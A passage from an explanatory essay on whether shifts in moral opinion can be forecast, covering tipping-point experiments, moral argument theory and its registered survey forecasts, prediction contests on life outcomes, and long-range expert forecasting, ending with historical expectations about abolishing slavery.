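| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
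| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 societies in the top four rows, the 96% success rate that Andreoni and colleagues report. A forecast of no change would have been right about 12. The researchers estimated people's expectations from the experiment itself, but the model still did well when they fitted it to half the conditions and used it to predict the others.

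The remaining 30 societies all had a tipping point of 43%, and 16 of them changed. A forecaster who knew only the payoffs would have predicted that none would change. The poll and the public information made people more confident that others would switch, without altering anyone's payoffs.

In the baseline condition, the old norm survived even though almost everyone had come to prefer green. No more than 20% chose green at any one time, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, an economics website. When students could set the penalty, they made it too high for most societies to change. At first, those who still preferred blue chose high penalties. Later, those who preferred green did the same, to avoid the costs of a disorderly transition.

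This is good evidence that a group can keep a norm that hardly any of its members want, even when their preferences aren't hidden. But the only harm was lost earnings, and nobody had a moral conviction about blue. Everyone also eventually preferred green, which made change easier. According to *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, models in which everyone has the same preferences can make tipping look too easy.

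### Measuring thresholds outside the laboratory

A forecaster applying these models to a real dispute would need to know what people privately think is right, what they believe others do, and what they believe others think is right. Andrighetto and Vriens describe surveys that measure all three. The forecaster would also need to know who observes whom, how severely people punish dissent, and each person's threshold.

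Thresholds are difficult to infer from behaviour. Suppose three friends can all see one another. Ann has a threshold of 0, and Ben and Cara each have a threshold of 1. Ann acts, then Ben does, both before Cara looks again. Cara then joins them, and a researcher who counts the friends who acted before her will record her threshold as 2. Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion*, examined how 50 hashtags spread among 3.2 million Twitter users and found this kind of uncertainty in about 20% of first uses. For two in five hashtags, the way researchers handled the uncertainty reversed the conclusion about whether peer support helped the hashtag spread. The uncertainty must be much greater in surveys of moral opinion, which are often years apart, whereas Twitter records the time of every post.

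Researchers can instead ask people what they would do at each level of support. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, offered 399 people a choice between 100 points and a draw from an urn of 40 balls, in which a blue ball earned 300 points and an orange one nothing. The points were worth real money. Participants said whether they would draw if 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of four other people had drawn. When they could see that 90% of the balls were blue, those willing to draw at all needed an average of 0.3 others to go first. When only 50% were blue, they needed 1.83. When half the balls were hidden and 90% of the visible ones were blue, they needed 1.59.

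So a threshold depends on both the person and the option, and someone's threshold for accepting one medical technology may be a poor guide to their threshold for the next. Thresholds measured when an option is new may also go out of date as people learn more about it. A University of Zurich study has since shown that researchers can measure individual thresholds for adopting new behaviours, according to idw's *Why Some People Change Only When Enough Others Do* (2026), but both difficulties remain.

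Field tests of threshold models are rare. Granovetter describes one from 1977, in which David Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He worked out from 18 villages how thresholds varied with women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. His predictions were far better than those from standard methods when these characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. But some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their decisions, so this was not a true forecast. More recently, a European project called GREEN TIPPING has begun to monitor how renewable energy spreads between households and groups, according to CORDIS, the EU's research portal.

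### Why a tipping point does not come with a date

Even a forecaster who knew the thresholds fairly well might not be able to predict when a change would come. The table applies Granovetter's formula to a large population whose thresholds average 25%, varying the spread slightly.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Final participation | Rounds until a majority has joined |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | Never |
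| 12.3 | Nearly everyone | 35 |
| 13 | Nearly everyone | 11 |
| 15 | Nearly everyone | 6 |

No survey could reliably tell a standard deviation of 12 from one of 12.3. At 12.3, participation takes 18 rounds to rise from 5% to 8%, because each round brings in barely enough people to prompt more to join. It then jumps from 12% to 74% in four rounds. Sir John Cameron could forecast the rise of cremation by projecting a steady trend. Anyone who tried this at round 20 would expect a majority in about 300 rounds, but it would arrive in 15. The formula also doesn't specify how long a round lasts, which could be a day or a decade.

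The date is even less certain when a change depends on several people happening to act early. Suppose the chance of this is 5% each year. The change is almost certain to come eventually, and the average wait is 20 years, but it has a 23% chance of coming within five years and a 21% chance of taking more than 30. A decade without any sign of change would not alter the odds for the next decade.

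## Forecasting moral opinion from the arguments on each side

A threshold model describes how a change spreads, regardless of the reasons for it. In a public debate that lasts for decades, the reasons may matter a lot, because people keep hearing them long after the first protests or scandals. The researchers Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and Fredrik Jansson have built a forecasting method on this idea. Their *moral argument theory* predicts that an opinion will gain support if it has an *argument advantage*, meaning that people can justify it better than the opposite opinion using widely accepted kinds of argument.

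The theory borrows from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds. Some of these, such as harm, fairness and liberty, are about what happens to individuals. Others, such as loyalty, authority and purity, are about groups and the social order. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, list four assumptions:

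- People come across arguments for different moral opinions in conversation and in the media.
- Nearly everyone treats harm, fairness and liberty as relevant to moral questions, whereas loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives.
- People broadly agree on which kinds of argument can support which opinion, even when they reject the opinion.
- People are more likely to change their minds when an argument is of a kind they consider relevant.

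Supporters of same-sex marriage, for example, typically appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. According to the theory, liberals find only the supporters' arguments relevant, so when they change their minds they mostly move towards acceptance. Conservatives find both sides' arguments relevant, so the arguments alone don't push them either way. But as more liberals come to accept same-sex marriage, conservatives hear the case for it more often and gradually come to accept it too.

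The last assumption has some experimental support. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 Americans short arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuaded only conservatives. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Also, an opinion that shifts just after someone reads a short argument may well shift back.

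### A model in which the starting point does not matter

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out the process as a model. Let q be the share of liberals in the population, and let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion. At each step, a person has a small probability d of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. A conservative who disagrees with it switches with probability s, whichever side it supports. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with probability s, but away from it with a probability of only (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage. The share of conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion then changes at each step by:

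dsq(l − c)

This is positive whenever the opinion is more popular among liberals. The model has only one stable outcome, in which everyone holds the advantaged opinion, even if almost nobody held it at first. Early events can delay this outcome but not prevent it. If the theory is right, lock-in of the kind found in some social influence experiments should not last in moral debates.

### Measuring the advantage and making a forecast

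To measure an argument advantage, the researchers ask people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Participants then see a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", and tick those that support their own answer. They also tick those they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions*, give an example with four widely accepted kinds of argument: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If a participant thinks two of the four support "yes" and one supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The score for the issue is the average advantage across about 100 participants, and it can range from −1 to 1.

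People's own opinions make little difference to these scores. In the same study, liberals' and conservatives' scores had a correlation of 0.92, which makes it less likely that participants credit their own side with the better arguments. However, the score records only whether an argument applies, not how strong it is. If participants tick "harm" on both sides, the two cancel out, even if one harm is a death and the other is an inconvenience.

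The forecast uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of the share who hold an opinion divided by the share who do not. This keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%, and it means that the same push moves opinion further when people are evenly divided than when they nearly all agree. If AA is the argument advantage, the forecast for t years ahead is:

future log-odds = present log-odds + (α + β × AA) × t

Strimling and colleagues estimated α at 0.00 and β at 0.24 from the past trends of 97 opinions. Support for an opinion with no advantage should therefore stay the same.

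Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of people accept a practice and acceptance has an argument advantage of 0.2. The present log-odds are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405, and they rise by 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048 a year. Forecast acceptance is 43.5% after three years, 52% after ten and 88% after fifty, and it reaches a majority in the ninth year. Short-term forecasts are hard to test because the predicted change over three years is about as large as the sampling error in an ordinary poll.

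### Past trends in the United States

In 2019 the four researchers compared argument advantages with trends from 1972 to 2016 on 74 issues in the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. Support for gay rights, gender equality and racial equality had grown faster than support for abortion rights, affirmative action and suicide. According to Nautilus, in the model this difference depends on how clearly arguments about harm and fairness favour one side. Eriksson and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.61 between argument advantage and opinion change on 27 issues in a second American survey.

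These studies explain past trends, and the researchers measured the arguments at the end of the period. Someone in 1972 might not have thought of gay relationships as a matter of fairness. If so, the fairness argument may have spread along with acceptance instead of causing it. The agreement between liberals and conservatives doesn't settle this, since both groups had lived through the same debate.

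The most striking trend, growing approval of same-sex marriage, has other explanations. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld found that no other measured attitude in the United States had changed more or faster. He also showed that many more Americans came to know openly gay friends or relatives in the 1980s and 1990s, and that this contact influenced attitudes.

A fairer test is to forecast from an earlier year. Strimling and colleagues tested how well three methods would have predicted 63 opinions in the 2018 survey, starting from 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016. One method used argument advantage, another projected each opinion's past trend, and the third was the no-change benchmark. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error). Its last two rows show the later forecast of the 2021 survey.

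| Forecast | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 2018 to 2021, all 60 opinions | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 2018 to 2021, without 14 opinions tied to events | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Over eight years, forecasts based on argument advantage had about a third less error than forecasts that assumed no change. But a forecaster in 2010 could not have had these exact argument scores, because the researchers measured the arguments years later.

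### The forecast of the 2021 survey

Strimling and colleagues then registered forecasts for 102 opinions before the next General Social Survey data came out. The pandemic delayed the interviews, which took place between December 2020 and May 2021, and moved most of the survey online. The response rate fell from 60% to 17%, so some apparent changes in opinion may be changes in who answered.

The new survey included 60 of the opinions. The forecasts narrowly beat the no-change benchmark, the test of success the researchers had set in advance. They got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions and explained 13% of the variance in how much opinions changed. Projecting past trends got the direction right for 60% and explained 11% of the variance.

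Accuracy varied widely by subject. On homosexuality, the typical error was 1.9 points, half that of the no-change benchmark. On free speech for people who advocate military rule, it was 12.7 points, worse than the benchmark's 11.3. Between the two surveys, a police officer murdered George Floyd, setting off nationwide protests, and a mob attacked the US Capitol.

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without 14 opinions connected to these events. Those opinions were about police violence, the treatment of African Americans, and free speech for racists and militarists. The forecasts now got the direction right for 76% of opinions and explained 39% of the variance, while past trends got 61% right and explained 15%. These percentages imply that the forecasts got the direction right for only about 6 of the 14 excluded opinions.

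The researchers had not planned this exclusion, so the higher figures are much weaker evidence than the original ones. The exclusion is reasonable for testing whether arguments have a steady influence on opinion. The lower figures are a better guide to how accurate a real forecast would be, because nobody in 2018 could have known which opinions to leave out.

Even the 68% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the advantaged opinion is usually the liberal one. Eriksson and colleagues found that it was more popular among liberals on 90 of 108 issues. A forecaster who ignored the arguments and predicted that opinion would become more liberal on every issue would have made mostly the same predictions. The 60 opinions also fall into only 21 subjects, so they are not 60 independent tests. Correctly predicting which opinions change fastest would be better evidence for the theory, but that result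 depends heavily on whether the 14 opinions are counted.

### Trends in 94 societies

The 2025 study by Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues covers much more of the world, comparing argument advantages on 33 moral issues with survey trends from 94 societies, some going back to the 1980s. The researchers registered their main analysis before collecting ratings of the arguments from 965 people in the United States and Greece. Scores from the two countries agreed closely, at 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

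In the registered analysis, argument advantage correlated at 0.87 with the rate of change on ten issues from one group of surveys. On 15 issues from another survey programme, the correlation was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.83). Across all the data on all 33 issues, it was 0.63. Opinion also moved faster towards the advantaged side in societies that put more weight on harm and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity.

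The theory's predictions were much more accurate when the advantage was large. According to the study's estimates for all 33 issues, opinion moved in the predicted direction on 13 of the 16 issues where the advantage was larger than 0.3, but on only 4 of the 14 where it was smaller than 0.2. Most of the successful predictions concern sex, marriage and gender. The predictions were poor for lying, helping less fortunate friends, and whether convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free.

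The clearest failure was on equal rights for legal immigrants. This position had one of the largest argument advantages, 0.47, yet support for it fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration gave people economic and social concerns that the list of moral arguments leaves out. That is plausible, but it means a change in circumstances can outweigh even a large argument advantage for decades.

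The results also fit another explanation, that religion and tradition have been losing influence. When the researchers scored the same issues by loyalty, authority and purity, the correlation with opinion change was −0.65, about as strong as the main correlation but in the opposite direction. The side with the better arguments about harm, fairness and liberty usually has the worse arguments about tradition and purity, so opinion may have changed because arguments about fairness attract people or because of this decline. The two explanations would give the same forecasts until the decline of religion or tradition stopped.

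All of these trends had already happened, so the study tests explanation rather than prediction. Still, randomly chosen groups of countries changed in similar ways, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. This similarity would be surprising if moral opinion depended mostly on chance local events, although countries influencing one another could also produce it.

### Recent reversals in American opinion

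Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports a reversal on the issue that had been the theory's best example. The share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then dropped to 64% in 2023. It stayed near that level for three years and was 62% in 2026. Support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 2022 to 65% in 2026.

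Acceptance has not recovered since the first drop, which on its own could easily have been temporary. Downey (2023) doubted that it reflected a long-term reversal, because Gallup's figures vary considerably from year to year and this drop was bigger than most but not an outlier.

Between 2001 and 2022, the log-odds of acceptance rose by about 0.062 a year. At that rate, acceptance would have reached 76% in 2026, 14 points above the actual figure. If growth resumed now at the old rate, acceptance would take between six and seven years to return to 71%.

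The pattern of the decline is a bigger problem for the theory than its size. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations fell by 21 points among Republicans, to 35%, while Democrats hardly changed. In the model, conservatives move towards the advantaged opinion whenever it is more popular among liberals, and faster when the gap is wider. Republicans moved away from that opinion despite a wide gap. Party is only a rough guide to moral outlook, but the two overlap heavily. Gallup notes that the change came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. The theory does not account for the influence of party leaders, although party cues had powerful effects in the political experiments by Macy and colleagues.

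Opinion has moved on other issues too. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that between 2025 and 2026, acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to a record low of 83%, and acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 67% to 58%. One year's figures could again be a blip, and acceptance of most behaviours remains higher than it was 25 years ago. Some changes still seem to favour the theory. Acceptance of the death penalty and of medical testing on animals also reached record lows, and opponents of both can easily appeal to harm.

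The best test would use the General Social Survey, for which the theorists made their forecasts. They published predictions for all 102 opinions at two-year intervals up to 2030, and expected their method to be measurably better than trend projection from 2022 onwards. In the 2022 survey, 63% of Americans said that same-sex relations were not wrong at all, according to Baptist News Global, and the long-term trend was still upward. This fits the forecasts, but the interviews took place before the drop that Gallup recorded in 2023.

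Same-sex marriage already fitted less well. Burge reports in *There's A Backlash Against Same-Sex Marriage Among Growing Group Of Christians* that support rose by 11 points between 2014 and 2018, then slipped by one point to 67% in 2022. Any positive argument advantage implies a rise between 2018 and 2022. An advantage of 0.25, for example, would have raised support from 68% to about 73%. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, has since released the 2024 data, the first collected after the Gallup drop. In their 2025 paper, the theorists still cited only the 2021 result as evidence that they could predict future change.

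### Whether events fade while arguments persist

Strimling and colleagues had already addressed such reversals in 2022, arguing that sudden events can move opinion a long way but only for a limited time, whereas arguments keep moving it in the same direction. Forecasts should therefore become more accurate over longer periods. The comparisons with the 2018 survey partly support this, since the method beat the no-change benchmark by the most in forecasts made six and eight years ahead.

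The reply holds even if the effects of events don't fade. In the equation behind the forecasts, each year's random change carries over to the next year in full. Arguments outweigh these random changes in the long run because they produce a steady drift that adds up in proportion to time, while random changes partly cancel out and their combined effect grows only with the square root of time.

The researchers illustrate the equation with a drift of 0.03 per step and random changes with a variance of 0.019. If each step is a year, opinion will have moved in the direction of the drift with the following probabilities:

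| Years ahead | Probability that the direction is right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 65% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 94% |

On these numbers, a four-year reversal would be unremarkable, and a forecaster would need decades to be confident about a modest argument advantage. But the calculation assumes that the random changes are independent and that the drift is constant. If opposition to gay relationships has become part of Republican identity, the pressure against acceptance could last as long as the arguments for it. The theory is also very hard to refute if every setback counts as temporary. The theorists could make it easier to test by stating in advance how long a reversal would have to last before they gave up the forecast.

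### Options that nobody has debated

The method is attractive for a new option because it doesn't require a past trend in opinion. Researchers could describe the option to about 100 people, ask which arguments apply to each side, and have a forecast within days. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* concludes that scores from such surveys are reliable even when the respondents are volunteers recruited online.

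The scores might not mean the same thing for an unfamiliar option. People who rate the arguments about abortion or the death penalty have heard them many times. With a new option, they would have to think of the arguments themselves, and they might miss the ones that later dominate the debate. Strimling is optimistic about this, telling Nautilus that positions "have their own logic as to what fits them" and that advocates can stretch it only a little. But every test so far has used issues familiar enough to appear in national surveys.

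The arguments about a practice can change, as they did with cremation. In 1874 supporters said that burial spread disease and opponents said that cremation would let poisonings go undetected, so a survey might have found only a small advantage for either side. Both arguments later lost much of their force. The advantage therefore depended partly on facts that nobody had yet established, and the same will probably be true for most new medical techniques.

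Strimling told Nautilus that the process also "can't work unless people are actually discussing it". Support for a practice could stay at its initial level for a long time, despite a large argument advantage, if few people know about the practice or a government stops them from discussing it. According to a policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies, where several of the theorists work, the model is also unsuitable for predicting opinion on technology. Many new options, such as in vitro fertilisation, are both moral issues and technologies.

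Researchers could check fairly cheaply whether argument advantages are stable. They could measure them for several dozen unfamiliar practices now, and again after the public has debated some of those practices. If the scores stayed much the same, forecasters could use the early scores with some confidence. If the scores changed, forecasters would first have to predict how debate would change them.

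## Prediction contests and expert forecasts of social outcomes

The researchers who registered forecasts of moral opinion were testing their own theory, so a poor result might only have shown that their method was weak. A prediction contest reduces this problem because many teams use the same data to predict outcomes that the organisers have held back, and all the predictions are scored in the same way. If hundreds of people try different methods and all do badly, the failure is probably not due to any single method.

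### Predicting individual lives

The best-known contest to predict social outcomes is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised in 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results from 160 teams. The data covered 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000, with 12,942 variables about each family from the child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family faced eviction, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training.

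The score was R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Even with an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average.

A model with four variables did almost as well as the best submissions. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and nearly all the teams predicted poorly for the same families.

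Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, thought the explanation could be either that luck plays a major role in people's lives or that social scientists' theories lack some important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

### Error that more data could remove

To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far from the best model's predictions. They divided the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

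expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

*Irreducible error* is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. *Learning error* is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose that in a group of children with identical data, half have a grade average of 2 and half have 4. The best prediction for each child is 3, which leaves an irreducible error of 1. If the model predicts 2.5, it adds a learning error of 0.25, for a total of 1.25.

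The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. A girl called Bella (the names are pseudonyms) did badly after her father died, but the researchers had collected the data for the predictions before his death. Charles was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 but had 1.75, in a term when he attended school online from the basement and often played video games. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, which no survey question covered.

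Data on more families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. More variables about each family would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more relationships to learn from the same number of families. Adding variables can therefore make predictions better or worse.

The term "irreducible error" is slightly misleading, since the amount of such error depends on which variables the forecaster has. Yan and Rahal (2024) object in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that an outcome may look unpredictable with one set of information and become easy to predict with another. Lundberg and colleagues' definition allows for this, but a low score in a contest therefore cannot show how much of life is due to chance.

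The same division applies to moral verdicts. Suppose a forecaster knows only a society's present values. If societies with identical values can reach different verdicts, those values don't determine the verdict, and the forecaster faces irreducible error. If identical values always lead to the same verdict but the forecaster has seen too few cases to learn which one, the forecaster faces learning error. Learning error is probably severe, because there are far fewer well-documented new options in history than there were families in the Challenge.

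### Newer models and national registers

Machine learning has improved greatly since 2017, but predictions of individual lives have improved much less. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 in the same American families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median improvement over a single-variable model was 0.01.

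Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes tend to change slowly or follow a regular course, so an earlier measurement is a good guide. However, Cantrell and colleagues used only well-established methods, so their results don't show how well the newest models could do.

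A Dutch contest included newer methods and far more people. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In the first phase, 147 participants used a detailed survey of 1,382 people. In the second, a smaller group used government registers covering about six million people.

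The score was F1, which combines the share of new parents that a model identifies with the share of its predicted parents who go on to have a child. A perfect model scores 1.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best model using registers | 0.59 |
| Language model or life-sequence model using registers | 0.57 |
| Survey answers about plans for children, alone | 0.64 |
| Best model using the survey | 0.76 |

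Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the survey models' scores. But when Sivak and colleagues tested the survey and register models on the same people, the register model still made larger errors. Unlike the registers, the survey asked people whether they intended to have children, and a simple model based on that answer alone did better than most of the survey models. Increasing the number of people in the register data beyond about 100,000 made little difference. This suggests that a forecaster of moral opinion might learn more from one good question than from millions of records, although people can hardly state their intentions about an option they have never considered.

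Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. They estimated that this chance alone would limit even an ideal survey model to an F1 score between 0.86 and 0.94. The best real model scored well below this range, so its errors also reflect missing information, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance.

A language model has done better at a different task. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained one on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans and used it to predict each person's next major event, such as a marriage or a new job. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best alternative. Most of the improvement was in timing, since it predicted the right event only slightly more often (61.6% against 58.2%). Some events are also easy to predict. For example,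 the start of military service is almost always followed by its end.

### From individuals to averages

These results don't rule out forecasting a moral verdict, because a verdict concerns a whole society and the Challenge did not test whether anyone could predict an average. The teams received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, so they already knew roughly what the average would be, and R² measured only how much their predictions improved on it. A team that predicted the average perfectly from data collected before age nine, but couldn't predict how families would differ, would have scored 0.

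Averages can be easier to predict than individual choices because individual differences cancel out. Suppose each person in a population of one million has a 60% chance of accepting a new option, and a forecaster cannot tell who will. If people decide independently, the share who accept it has about a 95% chance of falling within 0.1 percentage points of 60%.

People rarely decide independently, however. If p is each person's chance of accepting the option, n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's decisions, the variance of the share who accept is:

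p(1 − p) × [1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)]

The first term in the brackets approaches zero as the population grows, but the second does not. With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 5 points, however large the population. With a correlation of 0.05, it is about 11 points, so the share could easily be 50% or 70%. This kind of correlation arises when a scandal affects everyone or when people copy an early majority. Moral forecasting therefore depends on how strongly chance events push people in the same direction, and contests about individual lives provide almost no evidence on that.

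### Social scientists' forecasts of public attitudes

Igor Grossmann and colleagues ran two tournaments to test forecasts of averages directly, and reported the results in 2023 in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received past data on American trends and forecast each trend month by month for a year. The trends included life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. Six months later, 120 teams entered a second tournament, in which earlier participants could use the new data to revise their forecasts.

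On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical forecasts, such as the historical average, a straight-line trend or a random walk (the no-change benchmark). They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The more accurate teams tended to have expertise in the subject and members from several disciplines, to use simpler models and to base their forecasts on past data. These are correlations, so copying these features would not necessarily make a team more accurate.

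This is better evidence about moral verdicts than the Challenge, because the forecasts concerned whole populations and included attitudes such as racial bias. It suggests that general knowledge of psychology isn't enough to predict social change. But none of the forecasts concerned whether people would accept a new option, and attitudes usually change so little in a year that a forecast of no change would be hard to beat even with an excellent theory.

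Forecasters who rely on memory instead of data are also likely to misjudge how attitudes have changed. For *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change* (2022), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana asked Americans how public opinion had changed on about fifty issues and compared the answers with decades of polls. Respondents were wrong about most of the issues. They tended to overestimate how much more liberal opinion had become, largely because they thought past opinion was more conservative than it was.

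Someone who projects such a remembered trend into the future will probably expect too much change. Old polls can easily correct this mistake, but a new option has none. A forecaster who reasons from how quickly people accepted earlier options may be relying on the same faulty impressions.

### Forecasts over years and decades

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied expert forecasts since the 1980s. In his book *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists forecast political and economic events up to five years ahead. They struggled to beat experts from other fields, and forecasts of more distant events were less accurate.

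In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Participants had estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers or that their borders would change. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better).

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
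|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

All the forecasters were less accurate over longer periods, but so was the benchmark, which predicted no change. The nuclear specialists matched the benchmark over five years and had less than half its error over 25 years. Forecasters can therefore improve more on the benchmark over decades than over a few years, even though their own accuracy falls.

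Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Tetlock and colleagues think the nuclear specialists knew which countries had the means and motive to build a bomb and which ones outside pressure could stop. Knowledge of institutions may similarly help forecast some moral verdicts. For example, knowing the Catholic Church's position on cremation would have helped someone in 1930 forecast how cremation would come to be judged.

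The evidence is thin, though, because only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Moral opinion often changes slowly too, so it may suit long-range forecasting, but these results cannot show that it does.

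Much of the evidence for skilled forecasting comes from shorter periods. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a 2023 paper, describes tournaments that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015, in which researchers found several ways to improve volunteers' forecasts. One question was whether naval clashes would occur in the South China Sea. Forecasters can answer such questions by following the news, but the news is little help in predicting what people will consider acceptable in 2060.

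Rare events also matter much more over long periods. Suppose each year has a 3% chance of an event large enough to change the direction of moral opinion. There is a 97% chance that no such event occurs during a one-year contest, so a method that ignores them could do very well. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Slower changes can also make forecasts less accurate. Cantrell and colleagues warn of *temporal drift*, in which patterns a model learned from earlier data stop holding.

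Poor results over one year are equally weak evidence that forecasts over decades would fail. In the earlier illustration of how arguments move opinion, someone who knew the drift exactly would correctly predict the direction of change only about 59% of the time over one year, but 94% of the time over fifty.

Tests of forecasts that span decades are hard to find. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has studied old long-range forecasts, notes that many are too imprecise to score, and that even a precise forecast becomes hard to check if an agency stops measuring the relevant variable. Forecasters of moral opinion could avoid both problems by naming the exact survey question and year, and by arranging for someone to ask it again.

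## Moral revolutions and the widening moral circle

Registered forecasts of moral opinion rarely cover more than a few years, but people involved in past moral disputes often recorded how they expected those disputes to end. Their predictions are most useful for *moral revolutions*, which are large changes in a society's moral beliefs and practices. Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues found in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* that philosophers disagree about whether these changes must be fast, intentional or good.

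### What people expected before four moral revolutions

In his Glasgow lectures in the early 1760s, Adam Smith said that slavery "has hardly any possibility of being abolished". *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets* (Garrett, 2025) says that Smith considered slavery deeply immoral and usually more expensive than free labour. He expected it to last anyway, because people enjoy dominating others, feel little sympathy for those far below them, and would rebel before giving up their most valuable property. *Adam Smith on Vanity, Domination, and History* (Luban, 2012) describes this as a bleak theory in which slave societies become increasingly repressive.

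Few people in the eighteenth century knew more than Smith about psychology, institutions and history, but he was wrong about slavery in the British Empire. Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish it in most of the empire, and overcame the planters' resistance partly by paying them £20 million. Smith understood the owners' motives but did not account for a legislature where they were a minority that could be outvoted and bought out. In the American South, where slaveholders controlled the state governments, something like the rebellion he predicted began in 1861.

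The slave trade, which Parliament abolished first, had also looked secure. In June 1783, 273 Quakers signed the first petition to Parliament against it (Forgotten Victorians, *Quaker Petition to Parliament for the abolition of the slave trade 1783*). It described enslaved Africans as "entitled to the natural rights of Mankind" (Encyclopedia Virginia, *Quakers' Petition Concerning Slavery*). Lord North, a senior minister, praised the Quakers' humanity but doubted that Parliament could grant their request, because almost every nation in Europe had come to depend on the trade.

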